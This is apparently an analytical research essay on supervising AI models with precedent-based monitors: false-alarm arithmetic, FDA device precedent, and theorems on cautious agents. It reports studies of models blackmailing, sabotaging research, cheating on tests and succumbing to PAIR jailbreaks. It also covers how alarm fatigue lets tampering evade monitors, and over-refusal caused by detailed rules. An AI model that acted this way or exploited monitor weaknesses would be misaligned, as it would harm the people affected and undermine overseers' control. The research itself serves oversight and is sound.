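Caputo compares Dworkin's approach with Constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. He compares Sunstein's approach with a University of Washington project that collects cases to guide models. The researchers start with real questions, such as requests for legal advice, and ask experts which features matter. They then use a language model to vary those features and ask members of the public to judge the results.

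Neither principles nor cases fully settle how a model will behave in new situations. Anthropic's researchers found that a model could do fairly well with a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity, but they warned that its interpretation of this principle would depend on the text it had trained on. Cases are more concrete, but Caputo points out that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from them, which is the same problem as with the number sequence. He also objects to letting experts choose the relevant features, because this excludes other people's views before the public has judged anything.

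Caputo proposes combining the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate difficult cases under each one, and the public would decide them. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same decision, that decision would become a fixed point for later cases. Caputo says researchers need to test this proposal.

Overseers of the vault AI could use Sunstein's approach for behaviour that closely resembles an approved case, such as lowering a different shutter. It would be less useful for the new defence, which serves the same purpose but resembles nothing the AI did on the quiet nights. Dworkin's approach can justify the defence, but it requires more trust in whoever interprets the purpose. Dworkin admitted that a judge's final choice may be a matter of "feel or instinct rather than analysis".

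### Do precedents help people and models decide?

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written rules. They asked people, and separately a language model, to decide whether a Reddit community should keep or remove a comment, or to rate how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5. A decision counted as correct if it matched the community moderators' decision or the relevant group's average rating.

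The method first uses software to find the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. The person or model then marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable, and the cases marked as precedents determine the decision. In the comparison condition, participants received the community's published rules or the guidelines for rating toxicity.

Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform took part. The figures below are the percentage-point gains in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, for both the participants and the model.

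| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Often saw toxic content, never a target of it | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Often saw toxic content and had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit community about Covid-19 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit community about games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit community that judges personal disputes | No significant gain | No significant gain |

It also mattered whether the precedents were binding. After marking them, people gave their own final decision and were free to ignore the precedents. In the first four groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. People seem to have been better at judging whether an old case applied than at using it to decide for themselves.

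The community that judges personal disputes was the exception. There, free decisions were 20 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on rules, while binding precedents gave no significant improvement. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the community's moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous material, but don't have enough data to be sure.

The study is better evidence about applying settled standards than about judging new kinds of behaviour. The precedents and the test cases came from the same collections, and the right answer was whatever the group had already decided. If none of the 15 retrieved cases had the right outcome, no choice of precedents could produce it. The results for people also come from few cases, including only ten comments for the Covid-19 community. At the vault, the software would retrieve 15 quiet nights as precedents for the new defence, and a careful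 reviewer would probably mark them all as not applicable.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to make a model generalize well by training it on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on examples. OpenAI partly did this in 2024 with deliberative alignment, which trained its o-series models to reason about written safety rules before answering.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed rules are the best basis for such reasoning. They compared a long set of rules covering twelve kinds of harm with a short instruction to consider social norms and the law, plus example cases. To show how a rule can block a harmless request, they describe a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that the teacher runs for the purpose. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse.

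They first put this material in the prompt without any training. The table shows how often a jailbreak method called PAIR then got a harmful answer.

| Model | No safety material | Detailed rules | Short instruction and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought 8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules on all three models, but both made the Llama models easier to attack than they were with no safety material. Only Deepthought benefited, perhaps because it was the only one built for reasoning. The detailed rules also led models to refuse more harmless requests. One such request was for advice on how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules made the models focus too much on words like "eliminate".

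They then trained two of the models on 500 examples that included written reasoning. On Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate fell to 38% after training on reasoning about rules and to 30% after training on reasoning about cases. On Deepthought, the rate barely changed, at 80% and 79%. Training Deepthought only to refuse reduced the rate to 51%, but made it much less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues also report that rewarding a model for good reasoning it generates itself improved safety and reduced unnecessary refusals.

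Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good actions alone with training on good actions and the reasons for them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted, and the rate fell only to 15%.

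The researchers next instructed the model that wrote the answers to think carefully about ethics, then removed the instruction before training. In the resulting examples, the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it now tended to explain why. A model trained on the best set of these examples misbehaved about 3% of the time, and with nearly three times as much data the rate fell to about 1%.

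In the most efficient training set, the model faced no temptation itself. Instead, it gave thoughtful advice to a user in a difficult situation, where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal. This set worked as well as the largest set of temptations but used about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the original tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations resembling the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

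The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it. The effect of the reasons is hard to isolate, because the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

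In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, without any demonstrations of how to respond to the tests. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This seems to conflict with Jose and Stastny's experiment, in which training on invented documents did not prevent misconduct. The results may differ because Jose and Stastny then rewarded their model for cheating, while Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks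 and when asked what they themselves think, so the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

A model might also learn to apply principles it has never seen before. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive at the time of use. The researchers tested five models on principles left out of the training. In paired comparisons, the trained models' answers beat those of models that simply had the principles in their instructions 82.5% to 94.7% of the time, and those of models also instructed to reflect on the principles 66.8% to 86.9% of the time. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles, although the training had not covered those fields. But winning a comparison only shows that an answer was better than the alternative, and both could have broken the principle.

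Good results in one set of new situations do not guarantee good behaviour in the next. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Reviewers who teach a model their reasons may get more legitimate generalization from it, but they still have to judge its behaviour in cases that neither the examples nor the tests anticipated.

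## Do monitors of this kind systematically penalize beneficial novelty?

A monitor that flags whatever its sanctioned cases do not cover will flag harmless new behaviour more often than harmless familiar behaviour, because its designers built it to do that. What matters is how much more often, and whether the harm it prevents is worth the extra alarms. A simple ratio measures the size of the effect:

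Penalty ratio = share of harmless novel actions flagged ÷ share of harmless ordinary actions flagged

If the ratio is 10, a harmless new action is ten times as likely to raise an alarm as a harmless ordinary one, meaning one that the approved cases cover. The ratio includes all harmless new actions, and some of these are pointless rather than beneficial. But a monitor that responds to unfamiliarity cannot treat the beneficial ones any better.

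Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for models that do something good in a new way. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a jailbreak detector that flagged real users' harmless prompts about two to five times as often as curated ones, which gives a rough idea of the ratio. Many of the real users' prompts were probably ordinary, so the ratio for unusual prompts may have been higher.

### A hundred thousand actions

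Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions. Ten are harmful, 2,000 are harmless but novel, meaning that no sanctioned case covers them, and the other 97,990 are ordinary and harmless. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions, 50% of the harmless novel ones and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good monitor, since it passes half of the harmless novel actions.

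The monitor raises about 1,500 alarms: 9 for harmful actions, 1,000 for harmless novelty and about 490 for ordinary actions. Only 0.6% of the alarms are for harmful actions. Harmless novelty accounts for 2% of the agent's actions but two thirds of the alarms. The monitor flags 50% of harmless novel actions and 0.5% of ordinary ones, a penalty ratio of 100.

The next table changes one figure at a time. When the number of harmful or novel actions rises, the number of ordinary ones falls to keep the total at 100,000.

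| Change | Alarms | Harmful actions caught | False alarms for each one caught | Penalty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,499 | 9 | 166 | 100 |
| The monitor catches every harmful action | 1,500 | 10 | 149 | 100 |
| It flags 0.1% of ordinary actions | 1,107 | 9 | 122 | 500 |
| It flags 5% of harmless novelty | 599 | 9 | 66 | 10 |
| It flags all harmless novelty | 2,499 | 9 | 277 | 200 |
| 20,000 actions are novel and harmless | 10,409 | 9 | 1,156 | 100 |
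| 100 actions are harmful | 1,580 | 90 | 17 | 100 |

Catching every harmful action makes little difference because harmful actions are so few. The monitor's developers don't control the amount of harmless novelty or the number of harmful actions, which both matter far more.

The table also shows that the penalty ratio is a poor target on its own. If the developers cut false alarms about ordinary actions by four fifths, the ratio rises from 100 to 500, even though reviewers have less to read and nobody is worse off. The developers could lower the ratio by flagging more ordinary actions at random, but this would help no one.

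### Rare attacks and common oddities

This arithmetic is familiar in computer security. Axelsson introduces it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because healthy people are so numerous that even a 1% error rate produces far more false positives than true ones.

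Axelsson then imagines a small office network that generates 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches every intrusion. If it wrongly flags about one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has much less effect. At the lower false-alarm rate, it reduces the genuine share only from 66% to 58%.

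His calculation uses a single false alarm rate for all harmless events. The hypothetical monitor's overall rate is 1.5%, but that figure does not show that the monitor is a hundred times as likely to flag harmless behaviour when it is novel as when it is ordinary.

Axelsson also worried about how people respond to alarms. He assumed that a security officer might tolerate half of them being false, but noted that research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested this was too generous, since most operators would already have stopped trusting the system by then. He also repeated old security advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. By the same reasoning, camera tampering at the vault would be most likely to succeed after a week in which the AI's inventiveness had led reviewers to clear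 dozens of harmless alarms.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that unusual activity on computer networks is usually not malicious. Ordinary traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and when a system flags unusual traffic, the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack or just something new. They also pointed out that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding meaningful exceptions.

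Axelsson describes the usual alternative, signature detection, which searches for attacks defined in advance. It does not penalize behaviour for being new, but it has difficulty detecting attacks that nobody has seen. Researchers suggested early on combining the two methods. An AI monitor that combined them would check new behaviour against forbidden cases as well as approved ones, and would give a match with a known hazard more weight than unfamiliarity alone.

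### When the outliers are people

Outlier detectors can treat people in the same way. In *FairOD* (2021), Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu point out that these programs look for rare members of a population, so they produce unjust results when someone's age, sex or ethnicity makes them rare but is unrelated to what the program is meant to find.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A bank looks for fraud by scoring how late in the day customers spend money. Daytime workers' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Night workers, who make 2% of the purchases, average 3, with the same standard deviation. The bank calculates a single average (0.06) and standard deviation (1.08) for all purchases, and flags any purchase more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average.

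The detector flags 0.7% of daytime workers' purchases and 59% of night workers', although nobody in the example has committed fraud. The bank's data included the night workers' purchases from the start, but there were too few of them to affect the average much.

The bank could fix this by calculating a separate average for night workers, much as Keenan and colleagues' detector compares an aeroplane only with other aeroplanes. A monitor's developers can do the same for a rare kind of behaviour they already know about, but not for behaviour that has never occurred, because there is no group to compare it with yet.

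### Will the penalty grow?

A monitor that blocks every action without a precedent can prevent new actions from ever gaining one. If the vault's monitor stops the new defence, nobody sees how it would have turned out and no examiner has a case to approve, so the defence is still unprecedented when the tenth thief arrives. These mistakes are also hard to notice, because blocking a good action produces nothing that anyone would investigate, whereas the harm from a wrongly approved action may eventually come to light.

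Suppose an agent finds 20 useful new kinds of behaviour each month and the monitor blocks them all. Without review, 240 kinds are blocked after a year, and the number keeps rising. If reviewers rule on half of the undecided kinds at the end of each month, the backlog never exceeds 20 after a review, however long the agent runs. Reviewers can therefore limit the backlog without ever clearing it, provided they keep making decisions.

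The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal includes a step that could help. When the monitor catches a model turning against its overseers, the overseers can shut it down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm, so that the blocked action becomes a decided case. The Center notes that this would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown caused a catastrophe, or if people were unable to judge the flagged case.

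Retraining could also conceal the penalty. If reviewers mistook the new defence for tampering and retrained the AI to avoid it, the AI might stop trying new defences. The monitor would then raise fewer false alarms and its penalty ratio might look better, while the vault became easier to rob.

The other reason to expect growth is that more capable models will probably act outside the approved cases more often. They can do more things that nobody has examined, and people give them longer and stranger tasks. In the invented example, raising the number of harmless novel actions from 2,000 to 20,000 increases the false alarms for each harmful action caught from 166 to 1,156. Similarly, in computer security, Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records to search and doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate.

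The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. The invented monitor flags about 1.5% of harmless actions. If each action independently had that chance of raising an alarm, a harmless task of 20 actions would have a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once, and one of 200 actions would have a 95% chance. These figures are too high because real alarms would tend to cluster in the same tasks, but an agent that had to stop for each alarm would still have trouble finishing long tasks.

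This argument is weaker than the one about blocked behaviour. More novel actions raise the number of alarms, but the penalty ratio stays at 100. Even the number of alarms would not grow if reviewers added cases as fast as the model acquired new habits, or recorded reasons that extended each approval to many later actions. A capable model may also do much of its extra work by combining familiar steps, and a monitor that judged each step separately would have little to flag. Such a monitor would also miss a harmful plan whose steps each looked innocent.

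Finally, capable models might do more harm as well as more good. If harmful actions became as common as in the last row of the table, the monitor would raise only 17 false alarms for each harmful action it caught. Axelsson made a similar point about intrusions and added that an office with that many would have a serious problem.

### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The United States has used a precedent test for medical devices for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices into three classes by risk. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. Nearly all devices reach the market this way.

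A new type of medical device has no predicate, meaning no similar device already legally on the market to compare it with. The Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) explains that such a device automatically goes into class III, the highest-risk class, and normally needs premarket approval, which is a heavier burden. A simple and probably safe device can start in the same class as a dangerous one because it resembles no existing device.

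In 1997, Congress created an exception, called De Novo classification, for new devices of low to moderate risk. At first, a manufacturer could use it only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) application. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, manufacturers have been able to apply directly since 2012.

According to the FDA's guidance page, *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency considers whether the available safeguards give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. If it grants the request, it publishes a summary of the evidence and the device can serve as a predicate for later ones, so competitors benefit from the first manufacturer's work. If it declines, the device stays in class III and the manufacturer may not sell it. The FDA can decline because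 the data are insufficient, even if nothing suggests that the device is unsafe.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than the devices that followed. She estimated the cost of such a delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to pioneer a new kind of device. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, she found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

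Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technologically novel a device was, and fell considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The delay seems to come mostly from uncertainty about what evidence the agency will want, so these results do not show that regulators distrust unfamiliar technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* also reports her contrast with drugs, which are more alike than devices and have been regulated for decades. Earlier studies found that going first was an advantage for drugs.

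Overseers of an AI model could therefore reduce the penalty without approving anything in advance, by stating what evidence they would accept about a new kind of behaviour. In the vault example, they might announce that they will clear any new defence if a guard finds the diamond in place and nobody hurt. The reviewers could then check the guard's findings instead of relying only on how odd the footage looked.

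Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives evidence that approval costs suppress useful inventions as well as delaying them. He compared types of device for which the FDA had loosened its rules with types for which it had not. Loosening the rules significantly increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This measures the effect of regulation in general, and the burden on novelty is only part of that effect.

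The same system let some dangerous devices through. More than 500,000 American patients received artificial hips in which metal moves against metal, most of them between 2003 and 2010. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that these hips entered the market through the 510(k) procedure and failed more often than hips made of other materials. One type had a failure rate of nearly 50% after six years.

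*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces one of these hips back through 95 earlier devices. A manufacturer could bring a new hip to market without first testing it in patients by claiming equivalence to an earlier device, or to parts of several, and those devices might have reached the market the same way. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the article, told Leland Kim of the University of California, San Francisco, that a manufacturer only had to show that its device was similar to a number of others.

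A monitor that approves behaviour for being similar to past cases can drift far from the original cases through a series of small steps. Suppose the vault's monitor passes any door closure within 10% of the length of one already in its file, then adds each closure it passes to the file. Starting from a closure of 10 minutes, it would accept 11 minutes, then 12.1, and after 25 steps about 108 minutes, without raising an alarm. The result model does not drift this way, because if one case is at least as strong as a second in every recorded respect, and the second is at least as strong as a third, then the first is at least as strong as the third. Developers who use a measure of similarity instead could prevent drift by comparing new behaviour only with cases that a person has examined.

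Bad predicates also remained in use after people had discovered the problem. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had undergone the most serious kind of recall, which means a high probability of injury or death. It identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 had at least one predicate that had also undergone such a recall. American rules allow this. Devices whose predicates had undergone a recall of this kind had 6.4 times the risk of one themselves, compared with similar devices whose predicates had not. Part of the difference may arise because some kinds of device are hazardous whatever their predicates.

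MedTech Dive describes a related study in which devices were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled if their manufacturers had cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because there had been more time to find those predicates' faults. A monitor's overseers could apply both findings by withdrawing an approval as soon as they doubt it, checking everything that relied on it, and giving more weight to approvals that have stood for a long time.

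A precedent test can delay good devices and pass bad ones, but these studies do not show that it does more harm than good. They leave out the dangerous new devices that manufacturers never submitted because they expected the FDA to refuse them. An AI monitor's records would have the same gap if a model learned not to attempt what the monitor would block.

### How many false alarms is one mistake worth?

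A high penalty ratio can be justified if the harm is bad enough. Let q be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, L the loss that an alarm prevents when it is, and c the cost of an alarm when the action is harmless, including the reviewer's time and any delay. On average, an alarm is worthwhile if

q × L > (1 − q) × c.

Solving for q gives the break-even threshold:

q > c / (L + c).

If a harmful action would cost $1 million and a false alarm costs $30, the threshold is about 0.003%, or one chance in 33,000. In the original example, a flagged action has a 0.6% chance of being harmful, which is 200 times the threshold. The monitor raises 166 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. At $30 each, those false alarms cost about $5,000, so the monitor pays for itself whenever a harmful action would cost more than that.

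A higher alarm rate for novelty may be correct. If all ten harmful actions in the example are novel, the 490 alarms about ordinary actions prevent nothing, while flagging novel actions produces all nine catches along with 1,000 false alarms. The developers should then flag fewer ordinary actions, which would raise the penalty ratio. If the harmful actions were mostly familiar, like the repeated swap at the vault, the alarms about novelty would prevent little. The ratio is excessive only when it exceeds what the difference in risk justifies, so overseers need to know how often new behaviour turns out to be harmful. This argument is better than the one American judges have used against new kinds of law, because it depends on figures that could be collected.

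The calculation assumes that reviewers stop every harmful action the monitor flags. Axelsson's remarks about tired operators make this doubtful. If reviewers who had checked 166 false alarms for each real one recognised only one flagged harmful action in ten, the loss from a harmful action would have to exceed about $50,000 for the monitor to be worth having. A monitor that raised fewer alarms might then prevent more harm, even if it flagged fewer harmful actions.

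The threshold also depends heavily on what an alarm does. If it only sends a guard to look, c is small and even a tiny chance of tampering justifies it. If it freezes the doors during a theft, a false alarm can lose the diamond. When c equals L, the threshold is one half, so the monitor should freeze the doors only if tampering is more likely than not. In Xu's meteor case, blocking the one plan that would save the Earth could do more harm than almost anything the plan might do wrong, so the threshold would be higher still. The defence of frequent false alarms therefore works much better for inspections than for automatic blocking.

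### Results that people can check

Overseers can avoid much of this trade-off when they can check a result directly. One example is a well-known puzzle from theoretical computer science, in which the task is to set a group of switches so that they satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in the position named. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have about 1,000 and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

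In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method of solving the puzzle can avoid this exponential growth. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo called the first version of the refutation he received "completely unreadable".

A case-based monitor would have had good reason to flag this proof. It contradicted an assumption that much of the field had relied on for nearly thirty years, through reasoning that experts could not follow. But OpenAI had verified the result with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so the mathematicians could know the proof was valid without a precedent for its method.

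Researchers came to understand the proof afterwards. An outside team led by Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included Impagliazzo and Paturi, prepared a more readable version before OpenAI published the work. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes simpler proofs that other researchers posted within days. If a monitor had blocked the original proof until someone understood it, researchers would have had less reason to look for simpler ones.

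Even here, people had to check that Lean had verified the right thing, because Lean can establish that a proof supports a formal statement but not that the statement means what its readers think. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem but still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof therefore changes the theory but does not help solve any real puzzle faster, and a company that wanted faster scheduling software could not have learned this from Lean's check.

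If a check this reliable were available for half of the harmless novel actions in the original example, the monitor could ignore those actions, and its false alarms for each harmful action caught would fall from 166 to 110. Most checks are less reliable. Jose and Stastny's models passed nearly all their programming tests by cheating, so a passed test is a good reason to ignore novelty only if the model could not have interfered with the test.

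Where no exact check exists, overseers may still be able to test performance. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One of its ideas is to assess a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. This is only a proposal, but the assessment would measure performance, which a manufacturer can show even if no similar device exists.

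Checking the result also doesn't reveal what else the model did to get it. A mathematician can judge a proof from the text alone. If an agent had broken into a hospital's servers to get the computing power for the proof, Lean would still have accepted every line, and the overseers would have needed another monitor to find the break-in.

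## What should follow when no sanctioned case covers a behaviour?

When a model is about to do something that no sanctioned case covers, a monitor can block the action, ask a person, allow and log it, or allow only a version that someone can undo. The best choice depends mainly on whether a mistake would be reversible and whether there is time to ask.

### Comparing the four responses

Suppose the file agent wants to make a deletion that its case base leaves undecided. The deletion has a 1% chance of being a harmful mistake, which would cost the company $10,000. Otherwise it is worth $50. Asking a reviewer costs $30, including the delay. The reviewer allows every harmless deletion but misses one in ten harmful ones. The agent could also move the files to a holding folder for a month, which costs $1. If the deletion was a mistake, restoring the files costs $100, but one time in a hundred nobody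 notices the mistake before the month is up.

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 99% × $50 | $49.50 |
| Ask | $30 + 1% × 10% × $10,000 | $40 |
| Allow and log | 1% × $10,000 | $100 |
| Allow only a reversible version | $1 + 1% × (99% × $100 + 1% × $10,000) | $2.99 |

The holding folder is by far the cheapest because it turns nearly every $10,000 loss into a $100 one. Without it, asking costs least at these figures. If only one deletion in 1,000 were harmful, allowing and logging would cost $10, while asking would cost $31. But a log helps only if someone reads it and rules on the case.

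Many actions have no reversible version, and an agent may not know which ones do. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they could not get out of, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to ask for help if they entered one. The robots needed less help than those trained by existing methods. However, a stuck robot is fairly easy to recognise, while an agent that has leaked a secret may keep working normally.

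Blocking can also do harm in an emergency. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes a simulation of a self-commanding ship with urgent orders to return to port. Twenty nautical miles from port, the ship learns that a sailor fell overboard 5 to 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still get home. Over 1,000 simulated voyages, a ship that kept a very cautious fuel margin rescued fewer sailors, however highly its designers valued a rescue.

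Less cautious settings had a different flaw. The ship sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor, though most people think rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. A ship that never abandoned a sailor it had spotted did nearly as well overall. No option here is a neutral default, so overseers need to decide in advance what a model should do if it cannot get an answer in time.

### An agent that respects precedent

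Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out how an ideal agent could avoid disasters that nobody had listed. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

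The agent can also leave a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It does so when a random sample from its beliefs suggests the mentor would do clearly better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

If nobody has ever opened the vault's outer wall, the agent cannot rule out a model that is identical to the real world except that all reward stops forever once the wall opens, because every observation so far fits both equally well. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this model, the worst case for opening the wall is zero reward, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

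Cohen and Hutter call their result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the "no reward after E" model divided by w. If c and w are both 0.01 and β is 0.999999, the chance that the agent ever sets the precedent is at most 1%. An agent that initially favours simple models has a smaller c for events that take longer to describe, so it needs a β even closer to 1 to avoid them.

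The theorem covers catastrophes that nobody can define or even recognise at the time, but it also covers good events. The agent would leave the first use of a new defence to the mentor, just as it would leave the first tampering. It can still improve on the mentor by using familiar actions better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

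Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

### How often would an agent have to ask?

An agent that asked its mentor about every decision would be as safe as the mentor but not much use. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent cannot avoid catastrophe while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions, even if the mentor is certain to avoid it.

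The proof places all possible situations on a line and divides it into many sections, each with its own right action. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets an answer for most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but the risks accumulate. An agent that makes 5,000 mistakes, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

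The outlook improves under two assumptions. The mentor must follow a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The second assumption is called local generalization:

|safety of the right action here − safety of the action that was right there| ≤ L × distance between the two situations,

where L is a fixed number. The agent uses a standard learning method to propose an action, then finds the nearest situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks again. It also asks at random now and then so that it keeps learning. Over a long enough run, the share of decisions it asks about approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. A reckless mentor would still produce a reckless agent.

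Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent makes T decisions, the number of questions grows no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Leaving out constant factors, this gives about 32,000 questions in a million decisions when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. When n is 10, the bound does not fall to one question per ten decisions until the agent has made 10²² decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a set of examples collected in advance could reduce it considerably. A case base could serve as that set.

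The proofs also assume that the agent can measure distance perfectly, but detectors built from trusted examples are far from perfect. Local generalization fails if the distance measure leaves out something important. For example, two nights with the same footage may have a distance of zero between them even though the diamond is there on only one of them.

### Why staying close to approved conduct is not enough

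Developers often train a language model to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a base model that has learned to imitate human text. A monitor could work similarly by flagging whatever an imitator of approved conduct would be unlikely to do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the training penalty fails in new situations.

A model that imitates people well should make uncertain predictions about what a person would do in circumstances its training data does not cover. It therefore gives some probability to actions the person would never take, especially simple ones. A model trained for reward can search for the most rewarding of these actions and take it every time, without departing very far from the imitator's predictions.

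The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is roughly the evidence an observer would expect to gather that the trained model, not the imitator, was acting. If the imitator would behave in a certain way with probability p, a model can always behave that way with a divergence of ln(1/p). A limit of 10 therefore allows a model to do every time what the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times.

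Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple unprecedented event, a plan can earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from an ideal imitator. The size of this divergence doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has learned from. With more data, the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complicated, but extremely slowly. They draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions all the time despite enormous datasets.

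In another of their experiments, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 10 or 20 on the divergence for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say little or nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the scoring program rated as neutral. GPT-3.5 chose the original teacher over the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the limit of 10 and 89% at the limit of 20.

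This supports only part of the argument. Staying silent is a simple plan, but the experiment did not test whether the most rewarding plans are generally simple. The theorem is about an idealised imitator that nobody could build. The teacher's behaviour was bad but not catastrophic.

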